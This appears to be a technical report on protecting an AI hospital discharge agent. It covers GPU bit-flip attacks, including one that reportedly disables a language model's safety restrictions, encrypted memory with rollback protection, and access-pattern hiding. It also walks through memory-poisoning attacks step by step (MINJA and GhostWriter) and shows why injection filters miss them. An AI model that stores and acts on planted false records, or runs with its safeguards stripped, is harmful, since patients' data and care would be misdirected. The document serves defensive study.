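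### How bit flips can ruin a model

Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges in rows of cells. If a program accesses one row rapidly and repeatedly, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. This attack, called Rowhammer, has been known on ordinary RAM for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* demonstrated it on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU.

One flipped bit can change a model's weight enormously. In the common 16-bit format, a weight consists of a sign *s*, an exponent *e* and a fraction *m*:

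value = (−1)^*s* × 2^(*e*−15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

A weight of 0.05 has a stored exponent of 10. Flipping the exponent's highest bit raises it to 26, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, to about 3,277. The error then carries into later calculations that use the weight.

In *GPUHammer*, a single flip of this kind reduced the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from 71% to below 0.1%. Flips in the fraction bits of a weight changed accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. The attacker therefore needs a suitable weight to be stored in a vulnerable memory cell, which took several attempts. After eight attempts, the models had lost more than 99% of their accuracy on average.

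A discharge agent with this kind of damage would probably write nonsense, and staff would notice. More selective changes would be more dangerous. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 or fewer targeted bit flips can disable a language model's safety restrictions. The hash of the weights wouldn't reveal either kind of damage, because the loader computes it before the bits flip.

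### How attackers got past error correction

NVIDIA's main recommendation against Rowhammer was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data. Researchers believe these GPUs store one byte of ECC for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can cause ECC to change the wrong bit and return bad data without reporting an error. On the A6000, ECC uses about 6.5% of memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%.

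ECC stopped the first Rowhammer attacks on GPUs because they caused few bit flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that causes many more. Memory chips try to prevent Rowhammer by tracking frequently accessed rows and refreshing their neighbours, so attackers also access decoy rows to disrupt the tracking. Earlier GPU attacks accessed the decoys as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor accesses the rows next to the target up to 6.6 times as often, and accesses only decoys when the chip is likely to be checking which rows are in use.

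With ECC off, the team recorded between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. GPUHammer had found about 16 per gigabyte. In the parts of memory tested, 387 groups of 16 bytes had two flips each, and two groups had three each.

The team then turned ECC on in its own A6000 and caused about one uncorrectable error per hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. A cloud server that takes 20 minutes to recover would be down for about five and a half hours per day.

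An attacker can also gain control of the whole machine. A GPU's page tables determine which memory a program may access. Lin and colleagues flipped bits in these tables to give an ordinary program access to protected memory, then gained full administrator rights on the host. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. ECC did not detect three flips in one group. Two flips triggered an error, but the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, which was long enough to complete the attack on hosts with the IOMMU turned off.

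NVIDIA has since published a security notice with guidance on GPUThor, but the attack has no CVE number, according to the research-computing consortium OSG (2026). The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gives 15 November 2026 as the release date for the exploit code. Owners of these four models should still turn on ECC, because it blocks the easier attacks. Some customers can't, because the cloud provider that rented the team its A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards had ECC off and didn't let customers turn it on. Owners who use ECC should also watch for sudden increases in corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

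### Bit flips and confidential mode

Neither study tested confidential mode, and the four vulnerable GPUs predate it. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the other GPUs they tried, including the A10, L40 and A30. *GPUHammer* also found none on the A100. The A30 and A100 use high-bandwidth memory, as the H100 does, but the *GPUThor* tests didn't include an H100. The H100's memory chips have their own error correction. According to *GPUHammer*, this will probably make attacks harder but not impossible.

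*GPUHammer* argues that confidential mode prevents one customer from corrupting another's data because each confidential VM gets a whole GPU, so an attacker can't place data next to the victim's. This is convincing for separate customers, but it doesn't cover an attacker already inside the VM. If a malicious document gets the discharge agent to run a GPU program, that program shares the GPU with the hospital's own model. The processor should still keep the GPU out of the VM's private memory, but no documented feature of confidential mode prevents bit flips in the model's weights or KV cache.

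The hospital can limit this risk by running any code from the agent in a sandbox without GPU access. It can also periodically hash the weights in GPU memory and reload them if the hash has changed. Stronger error correction and memory that counts accesses to each row would be more complete defences, but they require new hardware.

| Channel | Attacker's position | Shown under confidential mode? | Mitigation |
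|---|---|---|---|
| Size and timing of streamed messages | Anyone who can observe the network, including the host operator | No; tested on ordinary services, but the mode doesn't pad messages | Send complete answers at a fixed size; random padding helps only partly |
| KV-cache timing | Another user of the same model service | No; the mode has no feature that hides response times | Separate caches for each customer or patient |
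| PAGE404 | Another tenant on a slice of the same GPU | No; giving each VM a whole GPU should prevent it | Don't share the GPU; separate counters and drivers |
| Cross-GPU timing | A tenant on another GPU in the same server | No; the effect of confidential mode is unknown | Separate memory controllers; constant memory use |
| GPU bit flips | A program on the same GPU | No; the vulnerable GPUs don't support the mode | ECC as a first step; no untrusted GPU programs; repeated checks of the weights |

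## Protecting stored memory from the machine's operator

The discharge agent's memory has to survive a restart, so most of it sits on a disk that the host operator controls. The confidential VM protects a record while it is in RAM, but on the disk the operator can copy the files, replace them with older versions and log which ones the agent reads. Few existing systems deal with these attacks. Forough and colleagues compared seven systems and found that only one directly protects the confidentiality of memory, and it covers memory shared between running programs rather than records on a disk.

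*MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a five-layer design that covers the whole life of a record. The layers are listed here in the order in which a record of a patient's penicillin allergy would pass through them.

| Layer | What it does with the allergy entry |
|---|---|
| Extraction and update | Receives the doctor's note and turns it into a record |
| Storage | Encrypts the record and writes it to the host's disk |
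| Retrieval | Finds and decrypts the record when the agent needs it |
| Learning and evolution | Merges the record with others into a profile, and deletes it on request |
| Governance | Decides who may read the record, and logs every request |

### From the doctor's note to the discharge letter

Suppose a doctor types that a patient once had a severe reaction to penicillin. The note travels over attested TLS directly into the confidential VM, where a language model reduces it to a short record and an embedding model computes a vector for later searches. MemTrust gives each record its own key and encrypts it with AES-256-GCM before anything reaches the disk. It splits larger files, such as scanned letters, into blocks of 4 or 64 KB and encrypts each block separately. A vault inside the TEE manages the record keys under a master key, which the hospital can hold itself.

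The timing of a write can also reveal information, such as that a patient has just arrived. MemTrust therefore sends updates to the disk in batches at a fixed rate and fills the gaps with dummy writes.

Shortly before the patient goes home, the agent queries MemTrust for her allergies. Inside the TEE, MemTrust searches the decrypted data by keyword, by vector similarity and through a graph of related people and facts, then ranks the combined results. The vector index may be too large for the VM's RAM, so MemTrust keeps the most frequently used segments there and stores the rest encrypted on the host's disk. If the search needs a segment on disk, the VM fetches and decrypts it.

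The prototype runs on AMD SEV-SNP and uses two of its privilege levels. A small program at the highest level holds the master keys, while the databases and the Python code run at the lower one. Zhou and colleagues argue that an intruder who takes over the Python code still can't copy the master keys. That limits the damage after the intruder is gone, but until then the intruder can read any record the Python code can request.

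None of this stops a text attacker, whose false allergy entry MemTrust would encrypt as carefully as a real one.

### Masking records for an outside model

The search results go to a language model, which writes the letter. MemTrust can run an open model on a GPU in confidential mode. If the hospital prefers a commercial model on another company's servers, MemTrust sends the text through a proxy inside the TEE.

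The proxy uses fixed rules, text matching and small language models to look for personal details. It replaces "Jane Miller" with "[PERSON_1]", records the pair in an encrypted table and sends the masked text to the commercial model. When the answer comes back, the proxy restores the real name. The other software in the VM works as if it were connected directly to the model.

The outside company still receives the allergy, because the model needs it to write the letter, and may be able to work out who the patient is. A letter about "[PERSON_1], 84, retired lighthouse keeper, allergic to penicillin" identifies the patient to anyone from his town. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this kind of inference and consider the proxy most suitable for non-sensitive uses, or for cases with explicit consent and suitable precautions. Hospital records are highly sensitive, so a hospital's use would fall into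 the second category.

The proxy can also miss identifying details, and the paper doesn't report how often it does. Suppose it catches 99% of them and a set of notes contains 20. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A hospital that wants MemTrust's main guarantee should therefore run the model inside the protected boundary.

### Yesterday's recipient list

Encryption keeps the operator from reading the memory or inventing new records. It doesn't stop the operator from bringing back old ones.

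On Monday, the list of permitted recipients contains the family doctor and a pharmacy. On Tuesday, the hospital learns that a criminal has taken over the pharmacy's mailbox and removes the pharmacy from the list. That night, the host operator shuts down the VM, replaces Tuesday's encrypted list with a copy of Monday's, and restarts the VM, so the next discharge letter goes to the criminal.

AES-GCM accepts the old list because Monday's copy contains a matching ciphertext, counter value and tag, all written by the agent itself. As Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) point out in *CVM-Store*, a stale snapshot keeps its valid tags. The link between the VM and the GPU avoids this problem because both ends keep a count of the messages they have exchanged, but a VM loses any count held in RAM when it restarts.

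MemTrust's defence starts with a Merkle tree over the encrypted blocks. Public software logs use the same structure. When staff remove the pharmacy from the list, the hash of the list's block changes, and the root changes from, say, 51ae to e07b. After the restart, the VM reads Monday's list and computes a root of 51ae. If it has a record of the latest root, e07b, it rejects the list.

However, the operator can restore the whole disk, including Monday's tree and Monday's root. The hashes are then all consistent, so the VM can't detect that Tuesday's changes are missing. With a hash tree, only the root, one short value, needs protection instead of millions of blocks, but it must be stored where the operator can't replace it with an older version.

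### A counter outside the operator's reach

The usual solution is a monotonic counter, which *CRISP* (2024) describes as one that software can increase but can't decrease or reset. The VM stores a number with each root and raises the counter to match. If Monday's root is numbered 41 and the counter is at 42, the VM can detect that the root is out of date. A variant in *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) periodically records a hash of the whole dataset with the counter.

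Some older TEEs had such a counter in hardware, but it was slow. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured about 60 milliseconds per increase on Intel SGX. With that delay simulated, a data store completed only 12 operations per second. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports 13 increases per second. The counters also wore out within days of heavy use, according to a study that Sommer and colleagues cite. A hardware counter also stays behind when a workload moves to another machine, so *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) treats the counter's value as part of the state that has to move.

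Confidential VMs have no local counter. MemTrust's design allows the root to be kept either in secure non-volatile memory in the TEE or in a counter service with replay protection. Only the service looks workable on the prototype's SEV-SNP hardware, and the paper's description of the prototype mentions neither option, so it is unclear whether the prototype would have detected Monday's list.

CVM-Store, from the Technical University of Munich, does include an outside counter service. It works like this:

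1. The VM starts and proves through attestation what software it is running.
2. The hospital sends it the disk key and the details of the counter service.
3. The VM compares the number stored with its data to the number at the service, and refuses to start from older data.
4. While the agent works, the VM groups its writes into periods called epochs. It saves each epoch to the disk and then registers it with the service.

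The service needs attestation to verify which VM may advance the counter. Without it, the operator could attach a valid counter to a modified VM. The service also rejects clones. Otherwise, the operator could start two copies of the agent from the same up-to-date disk, then send the removal of the pharmacy to one and the next discharge request to the other.

The hospital has to run the counter service itself or have a company other than the host operator run it. If the service is unreachable when the VM restarts, the agent can't check whether its memory is current, and it should stop sending letters until it can.

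Waiting for the service after every write is slow, so CVM-Store lets the user choose how often to synchronise. The tested intervals ranged from 1 to 281 milliseconds. If the operator crashes the VM before an epoch is registered, the writes in that epoch can disappear. A crash loses at most one epoch in the stricter mode and at most two in the faster mode. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, the operator has a fraction of a second to undo the pharmacy's removal. The agent's software can close this gap by waiting for the service to confirm the removal before telling staff that the pharmacy is gone.

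MemTrust already uses an outside witness for its audit log. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, and the system periodically publishes the latest hash in a public ledger, so an operator who deletes entries covered by a published hash leaves a visible gap. The hospital could publish the memory's root in the same way. The operator could still roll back anything that changed since the last publication, so hourly publication would suit a log better than a recipient list.

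### Deleting a record by destroying its key

Some months later, the patient asks the hospital to delete the allergy entry from the agent's memory. MemTrust destroys the record's encryption key, which immediately makes every copy unreadable, including copies the hospital doesn't know about. Overwriting the file wouldn't be enough, because the operator may have backups and the hospital can't inspect the operator's disks.

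This works only if nobody can recreate the key. Zhou and colleagues describe both deriving keys from a master key in a hierarchy and storing a separate key for each record. If the software computes a record's key from the master key and the record's number, anyone with the master key can compute it again after the deletion. The hospital therefore needs a random key for each record.

Random keys have to be stored, which brings back the rollback problem. The key vault must survive restarts, so an encrypted copy will normally be on the operator's disk. If the operator kept copies of the vault and the record from the day before the deletion, they can restore both and restart the VM. The master key then opens the old vault, which contains the record's key, and the allergy entry can be decrypted again. A fresh root or counter prevents this if it covers the vault as well as the records.

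Even a counter doesn't help if somebody steals the master key later. The thief can decrypt an old copy of the vault on any computer, where no software will check the counter. The hospital can reduce this risk by re-encrypting the vault under a new key after each deletion and destroying the old key at the key broker, which is out of the operator's reach. With 200,000 records and 32 bytes per key, the vault holds only 6.4 MB of keys, so re-encrypting it takes a fraction of a second. Zhou and colleagues warn that in a system with billions of vectors, the key store becomes a large database itself.

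They call deletion by key destruction verifiable, and their proposed programming interface returns a cryptographic proof of the deletion. Such a proof could show that approved code destroyed its copy of the key, but not that no other copy exists.

The allergy may also survive in other records. MemTrust's learning layer regularly merges individual notes into a profile of the person, which has its own key. The survey *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes a mechanism that tracks which stored items depend on which others. When a user deletes a record, the mechanism blocks it from searches immediately, removes material derived only from it, and marks as invalid anything derived from both it and other records. In a test that stored, deleted and then probed for records, the share of probes that found deleted material fell from 100% to 0%. Such a mechanism cannot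 recall a discharge letter that the agent has already sent.

The vector computed from the allergy entry must also be deleted, because a vector can reveal much of its source text. In MemTrust's prototype, the vector database writes to disk through a driver that encrypts each block with keys derived from the hardware's measurement. The paper doesn't explain how destroying one record's key would erase that record's vector from those blocks. Keys of this kind also tie the files to one processor, so the hospital could lose the agent's memory if the machine failed. Using a key from a broker instead avoids that risk.

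MemTrust's "forgetting" is different from deletion. Each record has a strength *S*, which grows when the agent retrieves the record and finds it useful. After a time *t*, its score is

*R* = *e*^(−*t*/*S*)

When the score falls below a threshold, MemTrust moves the record to compressed storage instead of deleting it. A record with a strength of one year has a score of 0.14 after two years without use. An allergy may matter for the first time after ten years, so the hospital would have to exempt allergies from forgetting.

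### What the operator learns from disk reads

An operator who can't decrypt or restore anything can still see which parts of the disk the agent reads. Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026) note in *Opal* that the host can log every access without attacking the TEE. They consider the access pattern nearly as revealing as the query itself, since a search returns records similar in meaning to the query.

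MemTrust hides some of this. It pads each entry in its graph of people and facts to a fixed size and adds false links, so a patient with a hundred connections looks the same on the disk as a patient with two. For vector searches, it groups records into buckets and fetches several decoy buckets along with the one it needs. The TEE discards the decoys after decrypting them.

With nine decoys, an operator who sees a single read has a 1 in 10 chance of guessing the right bucket. Repetition weakens this protection quickly. Suppose the store has 1,000 buckets, and the operator knows from the news that a well-known politician left the hospital on two particular afternoons. The agent read the politician's bucket both times, each time with nine fresh random decoys. The operator keeps only the buckets that appear in both reads. Each decoy from the first read has a 9 in 999 chance of appearing among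 the decoys in the second, so the average number of false candidates left is

9 × 9/999 ≈ 0.08

In more than 90% of cases, only the politician's bucket remains. After that, a read that includes this bucket suggests that the politician, or someone else in it, is back in hospital.

More decoys help only a little. With 99 decoys per read, about 9.8 false candidates remain after two reads, one after three and 0.1 after four. The agent reads ten times as much data as before, but the operator needs only two more observations.

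The operator may not even need the news. Two unrelated reads of ten buckets each share 0.1 buckets on average, while two reads of the same record always share at least one. An overlap is therefore a strong hint that the agent has returned to the same record. If the agent used the same nine decoys for a record every time, the operator would always be left with ten candidates, but would recognise the group whenever it came up.

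Zhou and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to protection against "snapshot adversaries and honest-but-curious cloud providers". A snapshot adversary sees the storage at one moment, so it can't compare reads. An honest-but-curious provider follows the rules but studies whatever it sees. The claim is doubtful for this second group, because such a provider could keep ordinary storage logs and compare them later. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same method both as "best-effort protection" and as offering strong privacy guarantees, but the calculation above supports only the first description. Kaviani and colleagues similarly write that MemTrust's approach lacks provable guarantees and allows attacks that compare repeated reads.

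CVM-Store isn't designed to hide access patterns. The host can see file sizes, the number of stored objects and the pattern of reads and writes.

### Oblivious RAM

Decoys fail because the record stays in the same place. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) moves the record after every access. The disk holds a binary tree of encrypted buckets, and the software assigns each record to a random leaf. The record can be in any bucket on the path from the root to that leaf. A table inside the TEE lists each record's current leaf.

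To read the allergy entry, the TEE looks up its leaf and fetches a fixed number of blocks along that path. It then assigns the record to a new random leaf and later writes it back somewhere on the new path. The next time the agent needs the entry, the operator sees a read along the new path. In a tree with 16,384 leaves, any two reads have a 1 in 16,384 chance of following the same path, whether they are for the same record or different ones, so the operator can't tell from the paths whether the agent read the same record twice.

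The amount of data needed for each access grows with the logarithm of the store's size, so doubling the store adds only one level to the tree. The number of accesses also has to stay fixed, which is difficult for agents because they often follow links from one record to the next. A search that needs three steps instead of two would reveal something about the question.

Opal, a system from UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind, keeps this reasoning inside the TEE. The TEE holds a small graph of people, dates, projects and sources, without the text of any record. For a question about the patient's allergies, Opal works as follows:

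1. A language model in a TEE works out from the question which person, period and kind of document to look for.
2. Opal uses the graph to narrow the candidates, without accessing the disk.
3. It fetches 200 vectors from one ORAM store and ranks them.
4. It fetches the ten best passages from a second ORAM store, and the model writes the answer.

Every question leads to the same number of accesses. The operator can still see the fixed size of each batch and whether the agent is reading or adding a record. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* notes that the operator can also see when the system saves its state.

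Opal also checks for rollback. With each request, the user's device sends a secret and a counter value *c*. The TEE stores a record of the form

(*c*, *R*₁, *R*₂, MAC(*c*, *R*₁, *R*₂))

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the roots of the hash trees over the two stores, and the MAC is an authentication code made with a key derived from the user's secret. An old disk would have an old counter value. The user's device is thus the outside witness, and in the hospital's case this could be a server on its own premises. The tables and graph inside the TEE have weaker protection. Opal saves them only from time to time, so a crash can bring back the last saved version.

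Kaviani and colleagues prove that the disk accesses reveal only the information listed above and that the system detects tampering. The proof assumes that nobody has broken into the TEE, and it doesn't cover side channels inside the processor.

### Costs and evidence

Opal took 2.32 seconds to answer a question on Intel TDX virtual machines with B200 GPUs running the models, compared with 1.48 seconds for the same system on unencrypted storage. Calls to the language model accounted for about half of the 2.32 seconds. Adding a record took 0.94 seconds, roughly twice as long as without protection. Opal also needs about three times the storage space of a plain encrypted store.

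The tests used a year of synthetic emails, messages, documents and meetings. With Google's models, the passages Opal retrieved contained the right answer for 60.5% of the questions. Graphiti, an unprotected system, reached 56.9%, so the privacy protection didn't cause the misses. A search that misses four answers in ten is too unreliable for a discharge agent, which should look up allergies by patient number instead. Opal also deletes records that nobody has accessed for about a year, which suits a personal assistant better than a hospital.

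With encryption, integrity checks and rollback protection, CVM-Store wrote objects of 64 MB or more, such as model weights, within about 1% of the disk's full speed and read them within 1–19%. It handles short records badly, and an agent's memory consists mostly of these. In a test that imitated a mail server, it reached only 29% of the speed of an ordinary Linux file system. A hospital with a small agent memory could instead save all of it as one large object. At the measured write speed of 6.6 GiB per second, saving 64 MB would take about a hundredth of a second.

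MemTrust's headline figure is an overhead of less than 20%. Its more detailed figures are less consistent:

- The processor's memory encryption adds 2–3%.
- Integrity checks and staging buffers reduce throughput by 15–20% for scattered reads and by less than 8% for sequential ones.
- Running the extraction model on the processor makes it 20–30% slower.
- Protected retrieval needs two to three times the memory bandwidth, and the number of queries per second falls in proportion.

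The headline therefore can't include the protected search. The paper also says that the work grows linearly with the number of decoys, and that one decoy per read halves the throughput. Two or three times the work of an unprotected search therefore allows one or two decoys per read. The nine in the calculation above would need about ten times the work, and two reads would still be enough to identify the record.

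Zhou and colleagues say they evaluated MemTrust on 10,000 documents, 50,000 emails and a million facts, and they mention penetration tests. The evaluation section gives percentages for individual components, but it gives no results for that workload and doesn't describe the penetration tests. The paper is a preprint, two of its four authors work for the company Supermem AI, and MemTrust appears not to have been tested independently. The design is a useful list of what a protected memory needs, but the measurements are too limited to plan a system from.

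| | MemTrust | CVM-Store | Opal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the content of records from the operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detects an old disk | In the design; the prototype's description has no counter | Yes, up to the last registered epoch | Yes, with a counter on the user's side; saved internal state only up to the last save |
| Hides which record the agent reads | Only from an observer who can't compare reads | No | Yes |
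| Reported cost | Under 20% overall; two to three times the bandwidth for protected search | 1–19% for large objects; far slower for small ones | 2.32 instead of 1.48 seconds per question; three times the storage |

A single hospital can use a simpler method than ORAM by renting its own confidential VM, loading the whole memory store into RAM at startup, and searching it there. The operator then sees one bulk read and the later writes, which the hospital can send in fixed-size batches on a fixed schedule. In Opal's tests, a complete encrypted store with 524,000 entries took up 4.55 GiB. Kaviani and colleagues reject keeping such a store in RAM because they are designing for a provider with a million users, each of whom would take up that much memory while idle more than 98% of the time.

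## Separating memory access from the agent's reasoning

Suppose the hospital has encrypted the discharge agent's records and set up an outside counter, so the host operator can neither read the memory nor restore an old copy. An email that appears to come from the pharmacy on the recipient list gives a new address for the pharmacy, and the agent stores it. A week later, the agent retrieves the record intact and sends a patient's discharge letter to a criminal. Every encryption tag and counter value is correct because the agent wrote the false record itself.

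To prevent this kind of memory poisoning, the hospital has to control what the agent may store and retrieve. Experiments suggest that the hospital shouldn't let a language model decide this.

### Planting false records by asking questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, describe an attack called MINJA. It works on agents whose users share one memory. Such an agent stores each question along with its own reasoning, and it retrieves similar past questions as worked examples. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions. In the medical version, the attacker wants the agent to look up patient B whenever someone asks about patient A:

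1. The attacker asks a harmless question about patient A and adds a false explanation, such as that A's data is now saved under B.
2. The agent repeats the explanation as the first step of its reasoning, looks up B and stores the whole exchange.
3. The attacker asks similar questions with shorter and shorter explanations. The agent retrieves its earlier exchanges as examples and keeps reasoning in the same way.
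4. Eventually the explanation is gone. The stored record consists of an ordinary question about A and reasoning that leads to B.
5. A doctor asks about A. The agent finds the closely matching record and follows its example.

The team tested a medical-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones from other users. The agents produced the intended false reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions, and later for 76.8% of the victims' questions. Swapping patients in one hospital database worked 57% of the time, and swapping drugs in another worked 90%.

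The memories started empty or with only four records, which helped the attacker. When the number of harmless questions rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% for swapping patients but stayed above 80% for swapping drugs.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the patient swap with GPT-4o-mini in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. The attack succeeded in 62% of attempts when the agent's memory was empty, but in only 6–7% when it already held six correct records, two of them about the victim. In a similar test with Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 53% to zero.

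The agent retrieves only the records most similar to the question, so Sunil and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that a real hospital's millions of records would make the attack very hard. The difficulty probably depends on how many correct records the agent has about the same patient, and a newly admitted patient may have none. The test also used only one pair of patients and matched questions by spelling rather than by meaning. When GPT-4o-mini retrieved ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate rose to 38%.

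### Planting false records by email

A MINJA attacker needs access to the agent, but the criminal with the false pharmacy address only needs to send an email. Torres, Shrestha and Misra tested this kind of attack, which they call GhostWriter, in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026). They adapted five published memory designs to office work and ran them with four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each agent processed five simulated working days of emails, meetings and calendar events. The attacker then sent an email or invitation in one of 16 scenarios, and the user later made an ordinary request.

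The agents stored the false content in about 98% of cases and acted on it in about 60%. The lowest rate for any combination of design and model was 28%.

An attacker can also tune the wording so that the record is likely to come up later. GhostWriter compares the message *p* with a set *T* of typical requests:

score(*p*) = (1/|*T*|) × Σ cos(E(*p*), E(*q*)), for every *q* in *T*

E converts text into a vector. The attacker rewrites the message until the score is high enough. In the tests, the attacker used a different embedding model from the agents', so the attack doesn't require knowing which model the agents use.

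The agent's design also affects how often memory attacks succeed. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, ran 3,240 attack cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes stores information more readily and loads its memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model requests it. Multiplying the storage rate by the later-use rate for each type of attack gives an average success rate of about 43% on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw.

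| Study | Attacker's route | Memory beforehand | False content stored | Agent later acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Questions to a shared agent | Zero or four records, then other users' questions | 98% | 77% |
| Sunil and colleagues | Questions to a shared agent | Empty | 100% | 53–62% |
| Sunil and colleagues | Questions to a shared agent | Six correct records (GPT-4o-mini) | 27% | 6–7% |
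| Torres and colleagues | Emails and invitations | Five simulated working days | 98% | About 60% |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | Documents, messages and tool results | Not stated | 34% | 17% of stored cases |
| Dash and colleagues, Hermes | Documents, messages and tool results | Not stated | 67% | 65% of stored cases |

Storing less doesn't reliably solve the problem. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack designed for agents that extract and keep only selected information, and reports success rates of up to 95%.

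### Why filters miss a plausible lie

Many companies already scan incoming text for hidden instructions. These scanners look for commands, but a message like "the pharmacy's new address is…" contains none. Torres and colleagues gave GhostWriter's messages to DataFilter, a model trained to detect injected instructions, and it caught none. A ChatGPT model they prompted to look for injections caught 85% of the messages written as orders but only 6% of the polite ones. Dash and colleagues found a similar gap with four scanners, and retraining them didn't solve the problem.

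Another option is to have a model rate how trustworthy each new record is. Sunil and colleagues tried this with two models. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 records it rated, which left the memory empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 82 records the highest possible score, and 54 of those were poisoned.

Torres and colleagues combine a model's ratings with fixed formulas in a defence called AM-Sentry. In its middle setting, a model rates each record from 0 to 1 for usefulness *u*, reliability *r*, type *t* and origin *o*. AM-Sentry then computes

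*U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r* and *V* = *t* × (1 − *o*)

and stores the record if *U* is above 0.4 and *V* is below 0.6. Suppose the model rates the pharmacy's new address as essential (*u* = 1) but unreliable (*r* = 0). The guidelines give contact information a type score of 0.1 and an untrusted email an origin score of 0.2. *U* is then 0.6 and *V* is 0.08, so AM-Sentry stores the false address. In fact, contact information can never fail the second test, because *V* can't exceed 0.1. The formula treats instructions as dangerous and contact details as nearly harmless, but for the hospital a false contact detail is one of the most dangerous records.

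The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist and a second model to review the first one's ratings. With another check at retrieval, it reduced GhostWriter's average success rate to below 12% on three models and to 20% on Llama. The agents' answers became only slightly less accurate, but the attackers in this test didn't know about the defence. An attacker who did could word messages to mislead the reviewing models too.

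### Letting the model ask and a gate decide

A policy gate takes the final decision away from the language model. The model can request a memory operation, but ordinary code outside the model decides whether to allow it. The gate considers four things:

- The user's identity comes from the hospital's login system.
- The task comes from the session that the user opened.
- The record's origin comes from the software that received the information, such as the mail server.
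- The record's sensitivity comes from its type, such as an allergy or a recipient.

The gate must not take any of these from the model's output, because a text attacker can influence that output. If the output includes a claim that a doctor supplied the new address, the gate ignores the claim.

Suppose a doctor wants to discharge a patient named Jane Miller. A read works like this:

1. The doctor logs in and opens the discharge task. The hospital's software issues a short-lived ticket with the doctor's identity, the task and the patient's number.
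2. The model requests Jane Miller's allergies.
3. The gate checks that the ticket is for this patient, that the doctor may see allergies and that a discharge requires them.
4. The gate fetches the penicillin entry, along with a label that identifies its source, and passes both to the agent.
5. The gate adds the entry's sensitivity to the session's record, so that a later request to send data elsewhere faces stricter checks.

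If a hidden instruction makes the model request another patient's notes, the third step fails. The gate doesn't have to detect the hidden instruction.

The false pharmacy address leads to a write:

1. The mail server labels the email as external and unverified.
2. The agent reads the email, and the gate notes that the session now contains unverified material.
3. The model requests a change to the recipient list.
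4. The gate holds the request, because only a named member of staff may change the list.
5. A separate screen shows a staff member the old address, the new one and the source of the change. The staff member calls the pharmacy on the number already on file.
6. If the pharmacy denies the change, the staff member rejects it. Otherwise, the gate stores the new address with the name of the person who approved it.

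The confirmation screen must be outside the agent's control. If the model wrote the message asking for approval, the attacker could influence the wording. A simplified version of the rule is:

```
decide(request, session):
    origin = least trusted source in the session

    if request is a READ:
        allow if record.patient == session.patient
             and session.user may see record.type
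             and session.task needs record.type

    if request is a WRITE:
        if record.type is RECIPIENT:
            hold until a named staff member confirms
        if record.type is ALLERGY and origin is not CLINICIAN:
            hold until a clinician confirms
        if record.type is NOTE and record.patient == session.patient:
            allow, and store origin with the record

    otherwise refuse
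```

### What a signature on a record proves

The gate can sign each record together with its label:

signature = Sign(key, record ‖ origin ‖ approver ‖ time)

If someone later changes "external" to "clinician", the signature no longer matches. A valid signature proves that somebody with the key signed exactly this content, but not that the content is true. If a doctor copies a false allergy from a forged referral letter and approves it, the signature is still valid and correctly identifies the doctor.

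Signatures on incoming messages have the same limit. A signature can show that an email came from the pharmacy's mail system, but a criminal who has taken over the pharmacy's mailbox can send signed emails too.

Signed labels are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If the hospital learns that a criminal controlled the pharmacy's mailbox from Tuesday to Friday, it can find every record that came from the mailbox in that period. *MemAudit* (2026) addresses the harder case in which staff notice harmful behaviour first and must then work out which stored record caused it.

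### Credentials and labels

The simplest designs leave the access decision to the database. The hospital gives the agent a credential that opens only Jane Miller's records and expires after the discharge. It can also give each agent or user a separate part of the memory, called a namespace. Namespaces block the basic form of MINJA because one user's false records never reach another user. Dong and colleagues point out, however, that an attacker could still hijack an account. Namespaces don't stop GhostWriter, because its email goes into the victim's own namespace. Staff who treat the same patient need to share records, so complete separation wouldn't suit a hospital.

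CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), controls how untrusted data can affect a plan. One language model sees the user's request but no untrusted documents, and it writes the plan as a short program. For a discharge, the program might be:

```
notes  = read_notes(patient)
letter = draft(notes)
send(letter, family_doctor)
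```

A second model reads the notes and drafts the letter, but it can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. A hidden instruction in the notes can change the wording of the letter, but it can't add a recipient or another step. If the program took the pharmacy's address from an email, the interpreter would record the email as the source, and a policy could stop the letter from going to that address.

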